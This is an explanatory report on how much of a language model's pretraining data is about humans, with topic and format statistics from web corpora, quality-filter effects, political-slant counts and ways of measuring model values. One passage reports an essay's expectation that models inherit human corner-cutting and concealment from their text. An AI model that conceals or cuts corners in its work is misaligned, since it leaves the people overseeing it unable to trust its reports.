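# How Much of a Language Model's Pretraining Data Is About Humans, and Whether It Shapes the Model's Values

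## What pretraining is and what it means for text to be about humans

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. It acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the first phase of its training. Developers feed it trillions of words of web pages, academic papers, encyclopedia articles and computer code, and it learns to predict how each passage continues. People wrote most of this text, and much of it is about people, including their quarrels, laws, faiths and families. Many researchers therefore expect pretraining to give a model a partly human outlook before anyone trains it to act as an assistant. Whether they are right may depend on how much of the text is about humans, and there is no single way to measure that.

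### Predicting the next token

Developers first cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a run of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, writes this as $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$, the probability of token number *i* given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. This lowers the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the actual next token. The penalty for a token is one bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about ten bits if the probability was one in a thousand.

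*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates how a network can learn skills by predicting text. Suppose a document contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the beginning of a worked solution. Word frequencies are little help in predicting the next digits. A network that has learned long multiplication will assign high probability to the correct ones, so training favours networks that have learned it, although no one programmed it in. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares the pretrained network to a very sophisticated autocomplete.

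### From corpus to assistant

The Olmo 3 models are a convenient case because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data, which most developers keep secret. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used simple rules to filter out spam, adult sites, garbled text and languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. They then added academic PDFs, code, mathematics pages and Wikipedia to form a pool of about nine trillion tokens, and assembled a pretraining corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens from it.

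The data mixture is the proportions of different kinds of text that a developer trains a model on, which can differ from the proportions in the pool. Code was about 1.5% of the Olmo 3 pool but 6.9% of what the model trained on, because the team repeated it roughly three times. To choose the proportions, Ettinger and colleagues trained many very small models, each on a different mixture, and scored them on a set of tests. They then fitted a regression to predict the score from the mixture and searched for the mixture with the best predicted score. They were optimizing for test performance, so any change in the amount of text about people was a by-product.

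A quality filter is a classifier that decides which web pages enter the corpus, and "quality" means resemblance to the examples the developer labeled as good. For Olmo 3, the good examples were chatbot conversations, sets of instructions with answers, and plain-language explanations from a Reddit forum, and the bad examples were a sample of ordinary web text. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes another widely used filter, FineWeb-Edu, which imitates a large model's ratings of how educational a page is. That filter would score a page on photosynthesis much higher than a page of celebrity gossip.

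Many developers add a shorter phase, called mid-training, towards the end of pretraining. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it as a stage of training on a smaller, higher-quality data mixture, with progressively smaller adjustments to the weights, meant to improve particular skills such as mathematics. Olmo 3's mid-training ran for 100 billion tokens and was followed by further training on long documents. The result was a base model, a network that will continue any document it is given but has not been trained as an assistant. However, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions with answers, and the step-by-step working of reasoning models, in the mid-training data. An Olmo 3 base model has therefore already been trained on text that resembles an assistant's replies, which matters for any study that treats base models as the product of human writing alone.

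A base model can serve as a crude assistant if the prompt opens with sample conversations for it to continue. Marks and colleagues mention an early prompt that used fourteen. Developers now go beyond prompting and change the model's weights in post-training. Olmo 3's developers first trained it to imitate example answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that pass a check. For the larger of the two Olmo 3 models, producing the base model took about 47 days of computing, and post-training took about nine.

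### Three senses in which text can be human

Text can be human in three ways. It is human by subject if it is about people, and by authorship if a person wrote it. It is human by prediction if guessing the next words well requires some model of what the writer believes, wants, or assumes the reader knows.

A text's subject is the easiest to count. Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics, such as Politics or Food & Dining, and separately into 24 formats, such as Tutorial or Q&A Forum. They gave each page only its most prominent topic, whatever its style, so a book excerpt about a first date belongs to Social Life rather than Literature.

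Authorship does little to separate text about humans from other text. In 2022, Andreas described web text as mostly written by humans, with some exceptions generated by automated processes, and that description covers physics notes and source code as well as love letters. It is also dated, because chatbot-written text has since appeared on the web and developers deliberately add synthetic text, which a language model wrote or rewrote, to pretraining data.

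Prediction is the least obvious of the three, and Andreas gives the clearest account of it. In one of his examples, a character named Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, a version of GPT-3 wrote that Pat expects both to fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration before, the model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, and added that this was wrong. The physics is the same in both versions, so the difference came from the model's estimate of what someone in Pat's position would believe.

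Andreas also ran an experiment with a network small enough that he could examine its internal state. He generated 10,000 short documents, each a list of ten propositions such as "cats are mammals". Every document had one of three imaginary authors: one believed the propositions in set A, one believed those in set B, and one believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. Nothing in the documents named the author. After he trained the network to predict the text, a simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through a document. When he set that internal state to the average for A-type documents, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. The text was not about people and no person had written it, yet predicting it well required keeping track of what each author believed. Andreas concludes that models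 sometimes form partial representations of a writer's beliefs and aims, but he denies that this makes them humanlike in general.

Three ordinary documents show how much these senses differ. In the first, a beginner on a physics forum claims that a bowling ball falls faster than a leaf even in a vacuum. Someone replies that this is a natural thing to think, and true in ordinary air, but that without air resistance the two land together. By subject, the page is Science & Technology, so a count of text about people leaves it out. By authorship, it is human. By prediction, it is about as human as text can be, because the reply depends on what the beginner believes, where the mistake came from, and how to correct a stranger without giving offence. Marks and colleagues observe that continuing a forum thread generally means simulating the people in it.

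A recipe blog falls under Food & Dining, which is a human activity but hardly a study of human minds. A person probably wrote it, though that is less certain than it would have been a few years ago. Predicting the opening anecdote about a grandmother's kitchen requires some sense of a writer and an audience, while predicting the oven temperature requires knowledge of baking.

The subject of a Python file with comments is Software Development. A programmer wrote it, perhaps with an AI assistant. Most of its next tokens follow from the syntax and from what the program has to compute. But variable names reflect the programmer's purpose, and a comment reading "ugly hack, fix before release" records an intention, a standard, and a little shame at falling short of it.

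A count by subject can also overstate how much text requires an understanding of people. A table of election results belongs to Politics, but predicting it takes names and numbers and little understanding of how people think. Estimates still have to begin with subject, because that is the sense of "about humans" that researchers have labelled across whole corpora.

### The claim, and three ways to count

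The claim has two parts. The first is that models absorb a cultural prior from pretraining, meaning tendencies towards human ways of thinking and valuing that are present before any post-training. The second is that this prior makes their values humanlike. The Cosmos Institute's essay *Alignment By Default?* defends both. It describes a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do and how notions like help and harm relate, which a model picks up as a by-product of predicting text. In this account, post-training selects within that prior and does not build values from nothing. One can accept the first part and reject the second because, as the essay acknowledges, a system that models human norms perfectly need not be bound by them. Humanlike values also need not be good, and the essay expects models to inherit corner-cutting and concealment too.

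Marks and colleagues hold a related view, in which pretraining supplies a repertoire of characters (real people, fictional ones, machines from science fiction) and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. The strength of a leaning should follow the balance of the text, but if the prior is a repertoire, that balance matters less than whether a character appears often enough for the model to learn it at all. Even one percent of Olmo 3's corpus is 59 billion tokens.

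The share of text about humans seems relevant to how much a model absorbs about them because the training penalty is an average over tokens. A subject that fills a quarter of the corpus supplies a quarter of the terms in that average, so a model gains more from predicting it well than from predicting a rarer subject well. The share also seems relevant to values, because a model's defaults might follow what was common in its text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that pretraining usually accounts for most of a model's computing and data, and suggests that tendencies acquired so early may be difficult to overwrite. These inferences explain why people cite the percentage, but neither is secure, since some tokens teach a model far more than others.

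Three definitions of the share, all built from the topics of Wettig and colleagues, bracket the possibilities.

| Share | Topics it counts |
|---|---|
| Narrow human share | Politics; Religion; Crime & Law; Literature (which includes philosophy and linguistics); Social Life |
| Middle human share | The narrow share plus History; Entertainment; Education & Jobs; Art & Design |
| Broad human share | Everything except Science & Technology; Software; Software Development; Hardware; Industrial; Transportation |

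The 24 topics are published categories, but the three groupings are new to this report, and a reader could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere. For example, mental health falls under Health, so only the broad share includes it, though few subjects concern the human mind more directly. Depending on the definition, the share of the same web crawl that is about humans ranges from about a quarter to about 85%. Of the three documents above, the recipe counts only under the broad share, and the Python file and the forum reply don't count under any of the three.

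### What "values" means in the evidence

Researchers measure a model's values by asking it moral and political questions, by giving it scenarios and recording what it chooses or recommends, or by examining its internal representations. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses terms from economics for what the first two methods measure. Stated preferences are the principles a model endorses in the abstract, and revealed preferences are the pattern in its decisions about concrete cases.

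Stated preferences can differ from those revealed by choices. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading models a standard psychological questionnaire on ten basic values, including benevolence, security and power, and 15,000 multiple-choice questions drawn from advice-seeking posts on Reddit, in which each option expressed a different value. The two resulting value profiles correlated at only 0.32 on average. The figure was 0.41 for 47 people who took both tests, so the gap is, if anything, humanlike. These numbers are rough because each correlation is based on only ten values, and the models answered the multiple-choice questions so similarly that they hardly count as ten separate observations.

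The answer options a test allows also account for part of the gap between a model's stated and revealed rankings. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 models and found that Llama 3.1 405B's two rankings correlated at about 0.2 when it had to pick a side every time. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal" or "depends" on the abstract questions but not on the dilemmas. When the dilemmas allowed those answers too, the correlation for many models fell to zero or below because they mostly declined to choose.

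Internal representations can differ from both. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models (2026)* reports directions in models' internal activity that line up with human moral perceptions, and shows that pushing the activity along them shifts the models' moral outputs. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) compares internal readings with a model's own answers. Gemma 4 12B rated the motives of a doctor who reports a colleague's fraudulent billing, while classifiers trained on other stories measured how strongly the network represented each motive. On the scale used, 1 marks stories that state a motive outright and 0 marks stories that state its opposite. When the doctor reported inside the clinic, duty scored 0.69 internally and 1.18 in the ratings. Concern for others scored 0.05 and 0.79, so a questionnaire alone would have suggested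 a much stronger internal sense of the doctor's kindness than the classifiers found. For self-interest and the wish to harm, Wu and Shi found no reliable difference between the two measures. The study covers how a model judges someone else's motives, not how it would act itself, and a classifier may miss part of what a network represents.

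## Counting web pages by subject

A corpus made from Common Crawl comes without a list of its subjects, and site names are little help in working them out. In one cleaned sample, Wettig and colleagues counted about 18,500 websites with more than a thousand documents each and another 14.7 million with fewer. The largest included Blogspot and WordPress, which host blogs on all kinds of subjects. Finding out what the pages are about requires reading them, and 200 billion tokens is far more than people could read. Wettig and colleagues therefore had a large language model label a sample of pages, then trained small classifiers to copy its judgements across the rest. The topic labels from this system, WebOrganizer, are the basis for the narrow, middle and broad human shares.

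### How WebOrganizer labels a page

The team began with 1.64 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text. They removed noisy pages with simple rules and then removed duplicates, which left 200 billion tokens, about an eighth of the original. They kept sites such as Wikipedia and GitHub, which some developers take out of the crawl so that they can add them back by hand. The description published with the dataset, WebOrganizer's *Corpus-200B*, lists English as the only language, so the mix of subjects may well be different for Chinese or Arabic pages.

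Wettig and colleagues looked at existing schemes, including a volunteer-built web directory, Google's advertising categories and Wikipedia's subject tree, and drafted a set of broad headings. They then had Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, sort sample pages under those headings, and revised the headings after reading the results. For example, the model had trouble classifying some pages as either comment sections or discussion forums, so the team merged the two. They also folded rare subjects into larger ones. Mining, farming and manufacturing became Industrial, and mathematics went into Science & Technology. They wanted a short list of headings with a reasonable amount of text under each, which is useful for tuning a data mixture but poorly suited to measuring how much text concerns human minds and norms.

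For each page, the team gave Llama the web address, up to 50,000 characters of the text, definitions of the 24 categories, and five worked examples of difficult cases. Llama had to answer with the letter of one category and then explain the choice. The team shuffled the order of the categories for every page, because an option's position in the list may affect whether a language model picks it. They ran this procedure once for topics and once for formats.

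Running a model of that size over the entire corpus would have taken too much computation, so Wettig and colleagues labelled the corpus with classifiers of 140 million parameters, roughly one three-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. They trained the classifiers first on a million pages labelled by a smaller Llama model, and then on 80,000 pages labelled by the 405B model. The second round mainly improved performance on the categories that the classifiers had handled worst.

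On the 86% of test pages where Llama was at least 75% confident of its topic label, the small topic classifier agreed with it 93.5% of the time. For the topic with the lowest agreement, the figure was 87.1%. Llama reached the same confidence about format on 79% of pages, and there the format classifier agreed with it 91.8% of the time, or 80.5% for the format with the lowest agreement. Llama's own labels also varied. When the team reshuffled the categories and examples, about 2% of its topic labels and 3% of its format labels changed.

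These figures somewhat overstate how well the system works, because they measure agreement with Llama rather than with a human reader and leave out the one page in seven for which Llama's topic label was uncertain. Many of those pages probably have no single right answer. A report on a school board's dispute over prayer could reasonably go under Politics, Religion, or Education & Jobs. Wettig and colleagues also warn on the project's website that the labels may contain errors.

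Labelling errors affect a sum of topics less than any single topic, since a political page mislabelled as religious still counts toward the narrow share. Suppose 6.5% of the labels are wrong and the wrong labels are spread across topics in proportion to each topic's size. About 1.2% of the corpus would then leave the narrow group by mistake and the same amount would enter it, so the sum would not change. The sum would move by the full 6.5 points only if every error moved pages in the same direction, into the group or out of it, which is unlikely for a classifier trained to match all the categories.

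### Adding up the three shares

No subject dominates the corpus. The largest of the 24 topics, Entertainment, has 8.1% of the tokens, and the smallest, Adult, has 1.1%. The table arranges the topics by the first definition of "about humans" that includes them.

| Group | Topics, with percentage of tokens | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow share | Politics 7.9; Literature 4.9; Religion 4.8; Social Life 4.8; Crime & Law 3.1 | 25.5 |
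| Added by the middle share | Entertainment 8.1; Education & Jobs 5.5; Art & Design 2.4; History 2.3 | 18.3 |
| Added by the broad share | Finance & Business 7.5; Sports & Fitness 7.3; Health 6.5; Home & Hobbies 5.9; Food & Dining 3.6; Travel 3.3; Games 3.0; Fashion & Beauty 2.4; Adult 1.1 | 40.6 |
| In none of the three | Science & Technology 4.1; Software 2.7; Transportation 2.7; Software Development 2.2; Hardware 2.1; Industrial 1.7 | 15.5 |

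The narrow share is therefore 25.5%. The middle share is 25.5 + 18.3 = 43.8%, and the broad share is 43.8 + 40.6 = 84.4%. (The four groups add up to 99.9 because of rounding.)

Technical subjects take up little of the web. All six technical topics together make up 15.5% of the text, well below even the narrow share. Science & Technology has about half as much text as Politics and slightly less than Religion, and Software Development has less than Fashion & Beauty. At least for ordinary web pages, then, more of the pretraining text is about people than about technical subjects.

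Most of the difference between low and high estimates comes from the third row, text about everyday life and commerce. Whether this text is about humans in the relevant sense varies from page to page. A restaurant review contains a good deal about what people want from one another, such as politeness, fairness over the bill, and prompt service, while a page of mortgage rates contains almost none of that. A match report falls in between because it lists scores and substitutions but also assigns blame and conveys a notion of a fair tackle. If the goal is to find where a model could learn norms, some of that 40.6% belongs in the count, but subject labels aren't enough to determine how much.

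### What the category rules decide

The totals also depend on Wettig and colleagues' rules for hard-to-classify pages, which they wrote for other purposes. Pages are sorted by content rather than style, so novels and poems are scattered across the topics, and a chapter about a voyage to Mars may well go under Science & Technology. The 4.9% under Literature is mostly writing about books, language and ideas. This scattering has little effect on the total, because creative writing, which has a separate format label, makes up only 1.9% of the corpus. Even if all of it had landed outside the narrow topics, moving it in would raise the narrow share only to 27.4%.

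It matters more that mental health is placed under Health, since Health makes up 6.5% of the text. Counting all of Health would raise the narrow share to 32.0%, which is too high because most medical pages are not about anyone's mind, but leaving all of it out makes the share too low. The academic study of people is even harder to place. The topic definitions mention physics, chemistry, biology and statistics under Science & Technology and philosophy under Literature, but not psychology, sociology, anthropology or economics. A page on a conformity experiment could be classified under Science & Technology, which even the broad share leaves out.

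Some of WebOrganizer's rules inflate the human total. History includes geography, archaeology and detailed descriptions of tourist destinations, so part of its 2.3% is about places more than the human past. Other rules shrink the total. For example, financial crime and lawsuits go to Finance & Business, so the narrow share excludes a page about an embezzler's trial but includes one about a burglar's. Mathematics is merged into Science & Technology, which is outside all three shares, so the merger doesn't affect them, but WebOrganizer's figures can't show how much of the web is mathematical.

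The share falls to 20.6% if Literature is removed from the narrow group, on the grounds that linguistics and criticism are scholarship, and rises to as much as 33.9% if Literature stays and Health and all creative writing are added. Both choices are defensible, and the gap between them is twice as wide as the worst case for labelling errors on the confident pages, so better classifiers would do little to settle the question. Wettig and colleagues don't claim that their division of the web is the only correct one, and they suggest giving a page several labels as a future improvement. That would help with the school-prayer page, which now counts either entirely as politics or not as politics at all.

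### The same question with library codes

*ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, describes a collection of 23.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. The collection contains 24 trillion tokens, about 120 times as many as WebOrganizer's corpus, and uses a different labeling scheme. Each document has labels in twelve categories. Three of these give its subject at increasing levels of detail, using a free equivalent of the Dewey Decimal System that libraries use to shelve books. Code 5 is science, 51 is mathematics and 512 is algebra. Other labels cover the depth of reasoning, the education a reader would need, and damage done to the text during extraction. One set of page types comes directly from WebOrganizer's formats.

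The method is otherwise similar. A model with half a billion parameters learned to copy the labels of one with 32 billion, and its agreement with other annotators came within 3% of the larger model's. Labelling everything took 512 graphics processors about a week. A document can also have a second label in any category when two fit, an improvement that directly affects the school-prayer page.

Mathematics has its own code here, and *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* puts it at less than 0.5% of Common Crawl. The dataset contains 116 million documents with that code, which is 0.49% of 23.6 billion. If they are of average length, about a thousand tokens, they amount to some 118 billion tokens. Politics makes up 7.9% of WebOrganizer's corpus, so there is probably around sixteen times as much text about politics as about mathematics. This ratio is only approximate, because the two collections were cleaned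 differently and one figure counts documents while the other counts tokens, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion. Mathematics is scarce on the open web compared with text about human affairs, and developers who want a lot of it have to search for it or add it from other sources.

Library codes are no more neutral than WebOrganizer's headings. The Dewey system puts psychology in the same top-level class as philosophy, which suits a count of text about minds, but it puts medicine, cookery and business management under technology. Counting every top-level class except science and technology as human would therefore exclude health pages and recipes along with engineering manuals. In WebOrganizer's figures, moving only Health and Food & Dining into technology would cut the broad share from 84.4% to 74.3%. Second-level library codes are better for this purpose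 because they give medicine and engineering separate numbers.

### Counting by format

WebOrganizer's second set of labels describes the style, purpose and origin of a page. These labels better indicate whether a person is recognisably speaking. Personal blogs are the largest format, with 22.9% of the tokens, followed by product pages (11.5%), news articles (9.0%), comment sections and forums (8.3%), and navigation pages such as site maps and search results (7.9%). Academic writing makes up 2.7%, and documentation, which covers source code and technical manuals, makes up 0.6%.

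Seven formats consist mostly of people speaking for themselves, talking to one another, or writing stories and verse:

- personal blogs, 22.9%
- comment sections, 8.3%
- transcripts of speech, 2.5%
- user reviews, 1.9%
- creative writing, 1.9%
- personal "about" pages, 1.1%
- question-and-answer forums, 0.8%

Together they make up 39.4% of the corpus. Essays, memoirs, obituaries and other long nonfiction by professional writers make up another 6.6%, bringing the total to 46.0%. Where to draw the line is again debatable, since some transcripts record technical lectures, and a news article may quote a dozen people but fall into none of the seven categories.

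This count includes pages that a count by subject misses. The forum reply about a bowling ball and a leaf is in none of the three human shares, but it counts here because its format is a comment section or a question-and-answer page. The recipe blog is counted by subject but not by format, because WebOrganizer classes cooking recipes as tutorials, even if they mention a grandmother. Neither count includes the Python file.

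Topic and format are nearly unrelated. Wettig and colleagues measured how well one label predicts the other, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and got about 0.10. There are exceptions, such as documentation, which is mostly about software, but people generally write in a personal voice about all sorts of subjects, blogging about engines and tax returns as well as their marriages. We can therefore roughly estimate how much text is human by at least one of the two tests. If the labels were fully independent, the overlap between the narrow topics and the seven formats would be 25.5% of 39.4%, or about 10% of the corpus. The share meeting at least one test would then be 25.5 + 39.4 − 10.0, or about 55%.

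Combining the labels gives 576 possible pairs of topic and format. Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) used the same corpus to study data mixtures in *LinMix* and found that half of these pairs hold 94% of the text. They dropped the other half as practically empty.

### What quality filters keep

Developers usually run a quality filter over a crawl like this before training on it, and a filter that favours some kinds of page will also change the balance of subjects. Wettig and colleagues measured this effect for two filters. For each one, they kept the highest-scoring documents, about 30 billion tokens or roughly the top 15% of the corpus, and counted the topics and formats again.

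One was FineWeb-Edu, the filter for educational value. The other was DCLM-fasttext, a very simple classifier based on single words and pairs of adjacent words. It gives high scores to pages that resemble a reference collection of mostly conversations with GPT-4, so it is closely related to the filter used for Olmo 3.

| Percentage of tokens | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
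| Politics | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Literature | 4.9 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| Religion | 4.8 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| Social Life | 4.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Crime & Law | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Narrow share | 25.5 | 26.0 | 33.5 |
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Education & Jobs | 5.5 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| Art & Design | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| History | 2.3 | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| Middle share | 43.8 | 47.6 | 50.4 |
| Broad share | 84.4 | 73.7 | 80.2 |
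| Science & Technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| Seven personal formats | 39.4 | 25.2 | 53.1 |

FineWeb-Edu's filter barely changes the narrow share, which goes from 25.5% to 26.0%, but it greatly changes the mix of subjects within it. Text about family, friends and relationships drops to about a quarter of its former share, which in a trillion-token corpus would mean 13 billion tokens instead of 48 billion, while religion's share rises by two-thirds. Outside the narrow group, history's share almost quadruples and entertainment's falls by four-fifths. The filtered text still contains plenty about humanity, but it is the kind of material found in textbooks and encyclopedias. If a model picks up everyday norms from people discussing how to treat a sister-in-law, it would have much less text to learn them from, even though the narrow share is steady.

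Quoting a single figure is also risky because the effect of the FineWeb-Edu filter depends on the definition used. Under the middle definition, the filter raises the share of the corpus that is about humans, because it increases the share of history and education, but under the broad definition it lowers that share, because science nearly quadruples while sport, shopping and hobbies shrink.

DCLM-fasttext raises the narrow share to 33.5%, mostly by adding politics and literature, and barely changes the share of social life. It also roughly doubles the shares of science and software development, and reduces those of sport, travel, fashion, and home and hobbies. The larger of the two changes to the narrow share is only eight percentage points, although some individual subjects shrink or grow by a factor of four.

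The two filters differ much more by format. FineWeb-Edu cuts the share of the seven personal formats from 39.4% to 25.2%. Comment sections fall by nearly half, and encyclopedia-style articles rise from 3.6% to 15.2%. DCLM-fasttext raises the share of the seven personal formats to 53.1%. Comment sections increase by half, and creative writing almost triples. This may be because the filter's reference collection consists of conversations, which pages where people talk to each other resemble more closely. A developer choosing between these filters would also decide, probably without meaning to, whether about a quarter or about half of the web text is in a personal voice.

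Subject counts also don't show which pages a filter selects within a topic. The same amount of politics could consist of explanations of how a bill becomes law or of angry posts about the politicians who wrote it. Wettig and colleagues trained small models on randomly chosen pages, matching the mix of topics and formats in FineWeb-Edu, and recovered most of that filter's average benefit on tests. When they matched the mix in DCLM-fasttext instead, they recovered only about a third of its benefit. Much of the benefit of DCLM-fasttext must therefore come from which pages it selects within each category, which topic and format counts don't measure.

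Developers can also set the proportions directly, as Olmo 3's developers did when they searched for the best mixture, and this can change the human content more drastically than either filter. Wettig and colleagues ran such a search for MMLU, a set of exam questions on many academic subjects. The recommended mixture had 26.3% science, close to the maximum they allowed for that topic, and 0.1% social life. For HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can predict how everyday situations continue, the recommended mixture had 6.1% social life and only 2.3% science. They caution that these recommendations are sensitive to noise. But Baniecki and colleagues, using a different search method on the same topics, found an even narrower mixture for HellaSwag. It drew on eight topics, including Health, Home & Hobbies, Food & Dining and Social Life, and contained no politics, religion, literature or law.

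## Counting explicit political, cultural and moral content

Some pages about politics, such as an essay arguing for compulsory voting, express a view about how people should live together, but others, such as a list of polling stations, do not. If pretraining text shapes a model's values, text that argues for a policy, describes a custom or judges someone's conduct is an obvious place to look for the influence. A few research teams have tried to count such text directly, and they have made the most progress with politics.

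### Political slant in open corpora

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training data of three models whose pretraining corpora are public and do not overlap: Olmo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B (pretrained on a web corpus called RefinedWeb) and Pythia 12B (pretrained on the Pile). They randomly sampled about 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's main corpus and 200,000 from most of the other datasets. They left out the parts devoted to code and mathematics and removed non-English documents, so their percentages are shares of English prose documents and would be lower for a whole corpus.

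Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, based on its vocabulary ("death tax" or "estate tax", for example), the positions it supports and the aspects of an issue it omits. If only one model found a slant, the document kept the slanted label. The instructions equated left with Democratic or progressive views and right with Republican or conservative ones, so the models judged even pages from other countries by American party politics. Neutral documents include both recipes and even-handed accounts of a country's tax system. Ceron and colleagues use "politically engaged" to mean that a document has a slant.

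| Dataset | Use | Left (%) | Right (%) | Total (%) | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46 | 1.75 | 6.21 | 2.55 |
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84 | 2.17 | 6.01 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 mid-training | 3.06 | 1.85 | 4.91 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 pretraining | 3.13 | 1.38 | 4.51 | 2.27 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3 post-training | 2.27 | 0.36 | 2.63 | 6.28 |
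| Preference pairs | Olmo 3 post-training | 1.88 | 0.42 | 2.30 | 4.46 |

The six datasets contain, on average, about three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In the four sets used before post-training, the ratio is closer to two to one. The two post-training sets contain less political text, but a larger share of it is left-leaning.

The labels are only moderately accurate. On news articles that human experts had rated, the classifiers found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On a small set of documents from the training data, they found 81% and 89%. Because they miss more on the left, the real imbalance may be somewhat larger than the table shows. Ceron and colleagues also looked at which news outlets the slanted documents came from. Among documents from outlets with a known leaning, 80 to 86% came from left-leaning ones. This only weakly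 confirms the imbalance, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79%) leaned left.

These documents only partly overlap with the 7.9% of web text that WebOrganizer files under Politics. The left-leaning ones include many about renewable energy, farming in California and the representation of women in the media, and the right-leaning ones include many about Christianity, markets and gun laws. Sorting by subject would put much of this under Religion, Entertainment or Finance & Business, and would put a good deal of neutral reporting under Politics.

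### Whether the text explains the model's stances

To compare text with models, the team used the language model GPT-5.4 mini to classify whether each document supported or opposed eight broad policies. A corpus's stance score on a policy is $(S-O)/(S+O)$, where $S$ is the number of supporting documents and $O$ the number of opposing ones. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, so the score was $622/1056$, or 0.59. A score of 1 would mean that every document with a position was in favour.

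To measure the models' own stances, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires, including one that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They varied the wording and the instructions and sampled 2,160 answers to each statement. The table shows the scores calculated from their document counts next to the direction of the models' answers.

| Policy | RefinedWeb | The Pile | Models' answers |
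|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 0.59 | 0.54 | Favour |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 0.52 | 0.51 | Favour |
| Larger welfare state | 0.36 | 0.37 | Favour |
| Open foreign policy | 0.21 | 0.17 | Favour; Pythia divided |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.09 | −0.07 | Oppose; Pythia slightly in favour |
| Law and order | −0.13 | −0.16 | Weak in most models |
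| Budget restraint | −0.41 | −0.47 | Oppose; Pythia divided |
| Free-market economic policy | −0.49 | −0.47 | Oppose |

The correlation between a model's stances and those in its training data averaged 0.88 across seven model-dataset pairs. It was 0.92 for the Olmo 3 base model and its main corpus, 0.88 for Falcon2, and 0.66 for Pythia, which gave many unusable answers. Each pair's correlation is based on only eight points, one per policy, so the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for Falcon2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98, and the one for Pythia includes zero.

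A bigger difficulty is that the corpora are nearly interchangeable. Their stances correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and those of RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. If two corpora correlate at $r_{12}$ and a model correlates with one of them at $r_{23}$, its correlation with the other must lie within

$$r_{12}\,r_{23} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_{23}^2)}.$$

With 0.997 and 0.88, the range is about 0.84 to 0.91. Falcon2 must therefore match the Pile, which was not in its training data, better than Pythia does. The comparison can't distinguish the influence of a particular corpus from a pattern of opinion common to most English text online.

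A base model's opinions must come from its training text, since it has nothing else to learn them from. But only about one in twenty documents is slanted, and the correlation doesn't show whether the model's stances come from those documents or from the rest, through the kinds of people and behaviour they present as normal. It also doesn't show how much the model's stances would change if a developer rebalanced the slanted documents. Ceron and colleagues make no causal claim, and testing one would require training models on altered data.

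### Culture at each stage of training

Cultural content is harder to count, because almost anything people do can be part of a culture. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used the language model Command A to tag 5.6 million samples from ten datasets. Four of the tags are cultural knowledge (a question about a Nepali festival), social dynamics (how to approach strangers in America), preferences (a British user's regret over Brexit) and bias (a question that invites a stereotype). A fifth, general culture, covers passing references to things like food, holidays and named people or places. A sample counts as cultural if it has any of these five tags. Each sample also has tags for its language, its domain and the place it describes.

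The share of cultural samples was 65.0% in CulturaX, a multilingual pretraining corpus; 12.1% in Olmo 3's example answers; 17.9% in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset; and 0.8% in OpenThoughts, a set of worked reasoning problems. Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline through training, but the overall share is higher in the preference data than in the example answers. Much of that difference comes from mathematics, which makes up 42% of the tagged example answers but only 4% of the preference data, and very little of it is cultural in either. Within the humanities and arts, the share falls at every step, from 88% to 49%, 36% and 26%.

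The drop after pretraining is real but probably exaggerated, because the team tagged whole documents from the pretraining corpus but only the user's prompts from the later datasets. A full web page has more room for a cultural reference than a two-line request. The 65% figure also can't be applied to an English corpus like Olmo 3's, because English makes up only about 12% of the sample. The team took up to 100,000 English documents and 10,000 from each other language.

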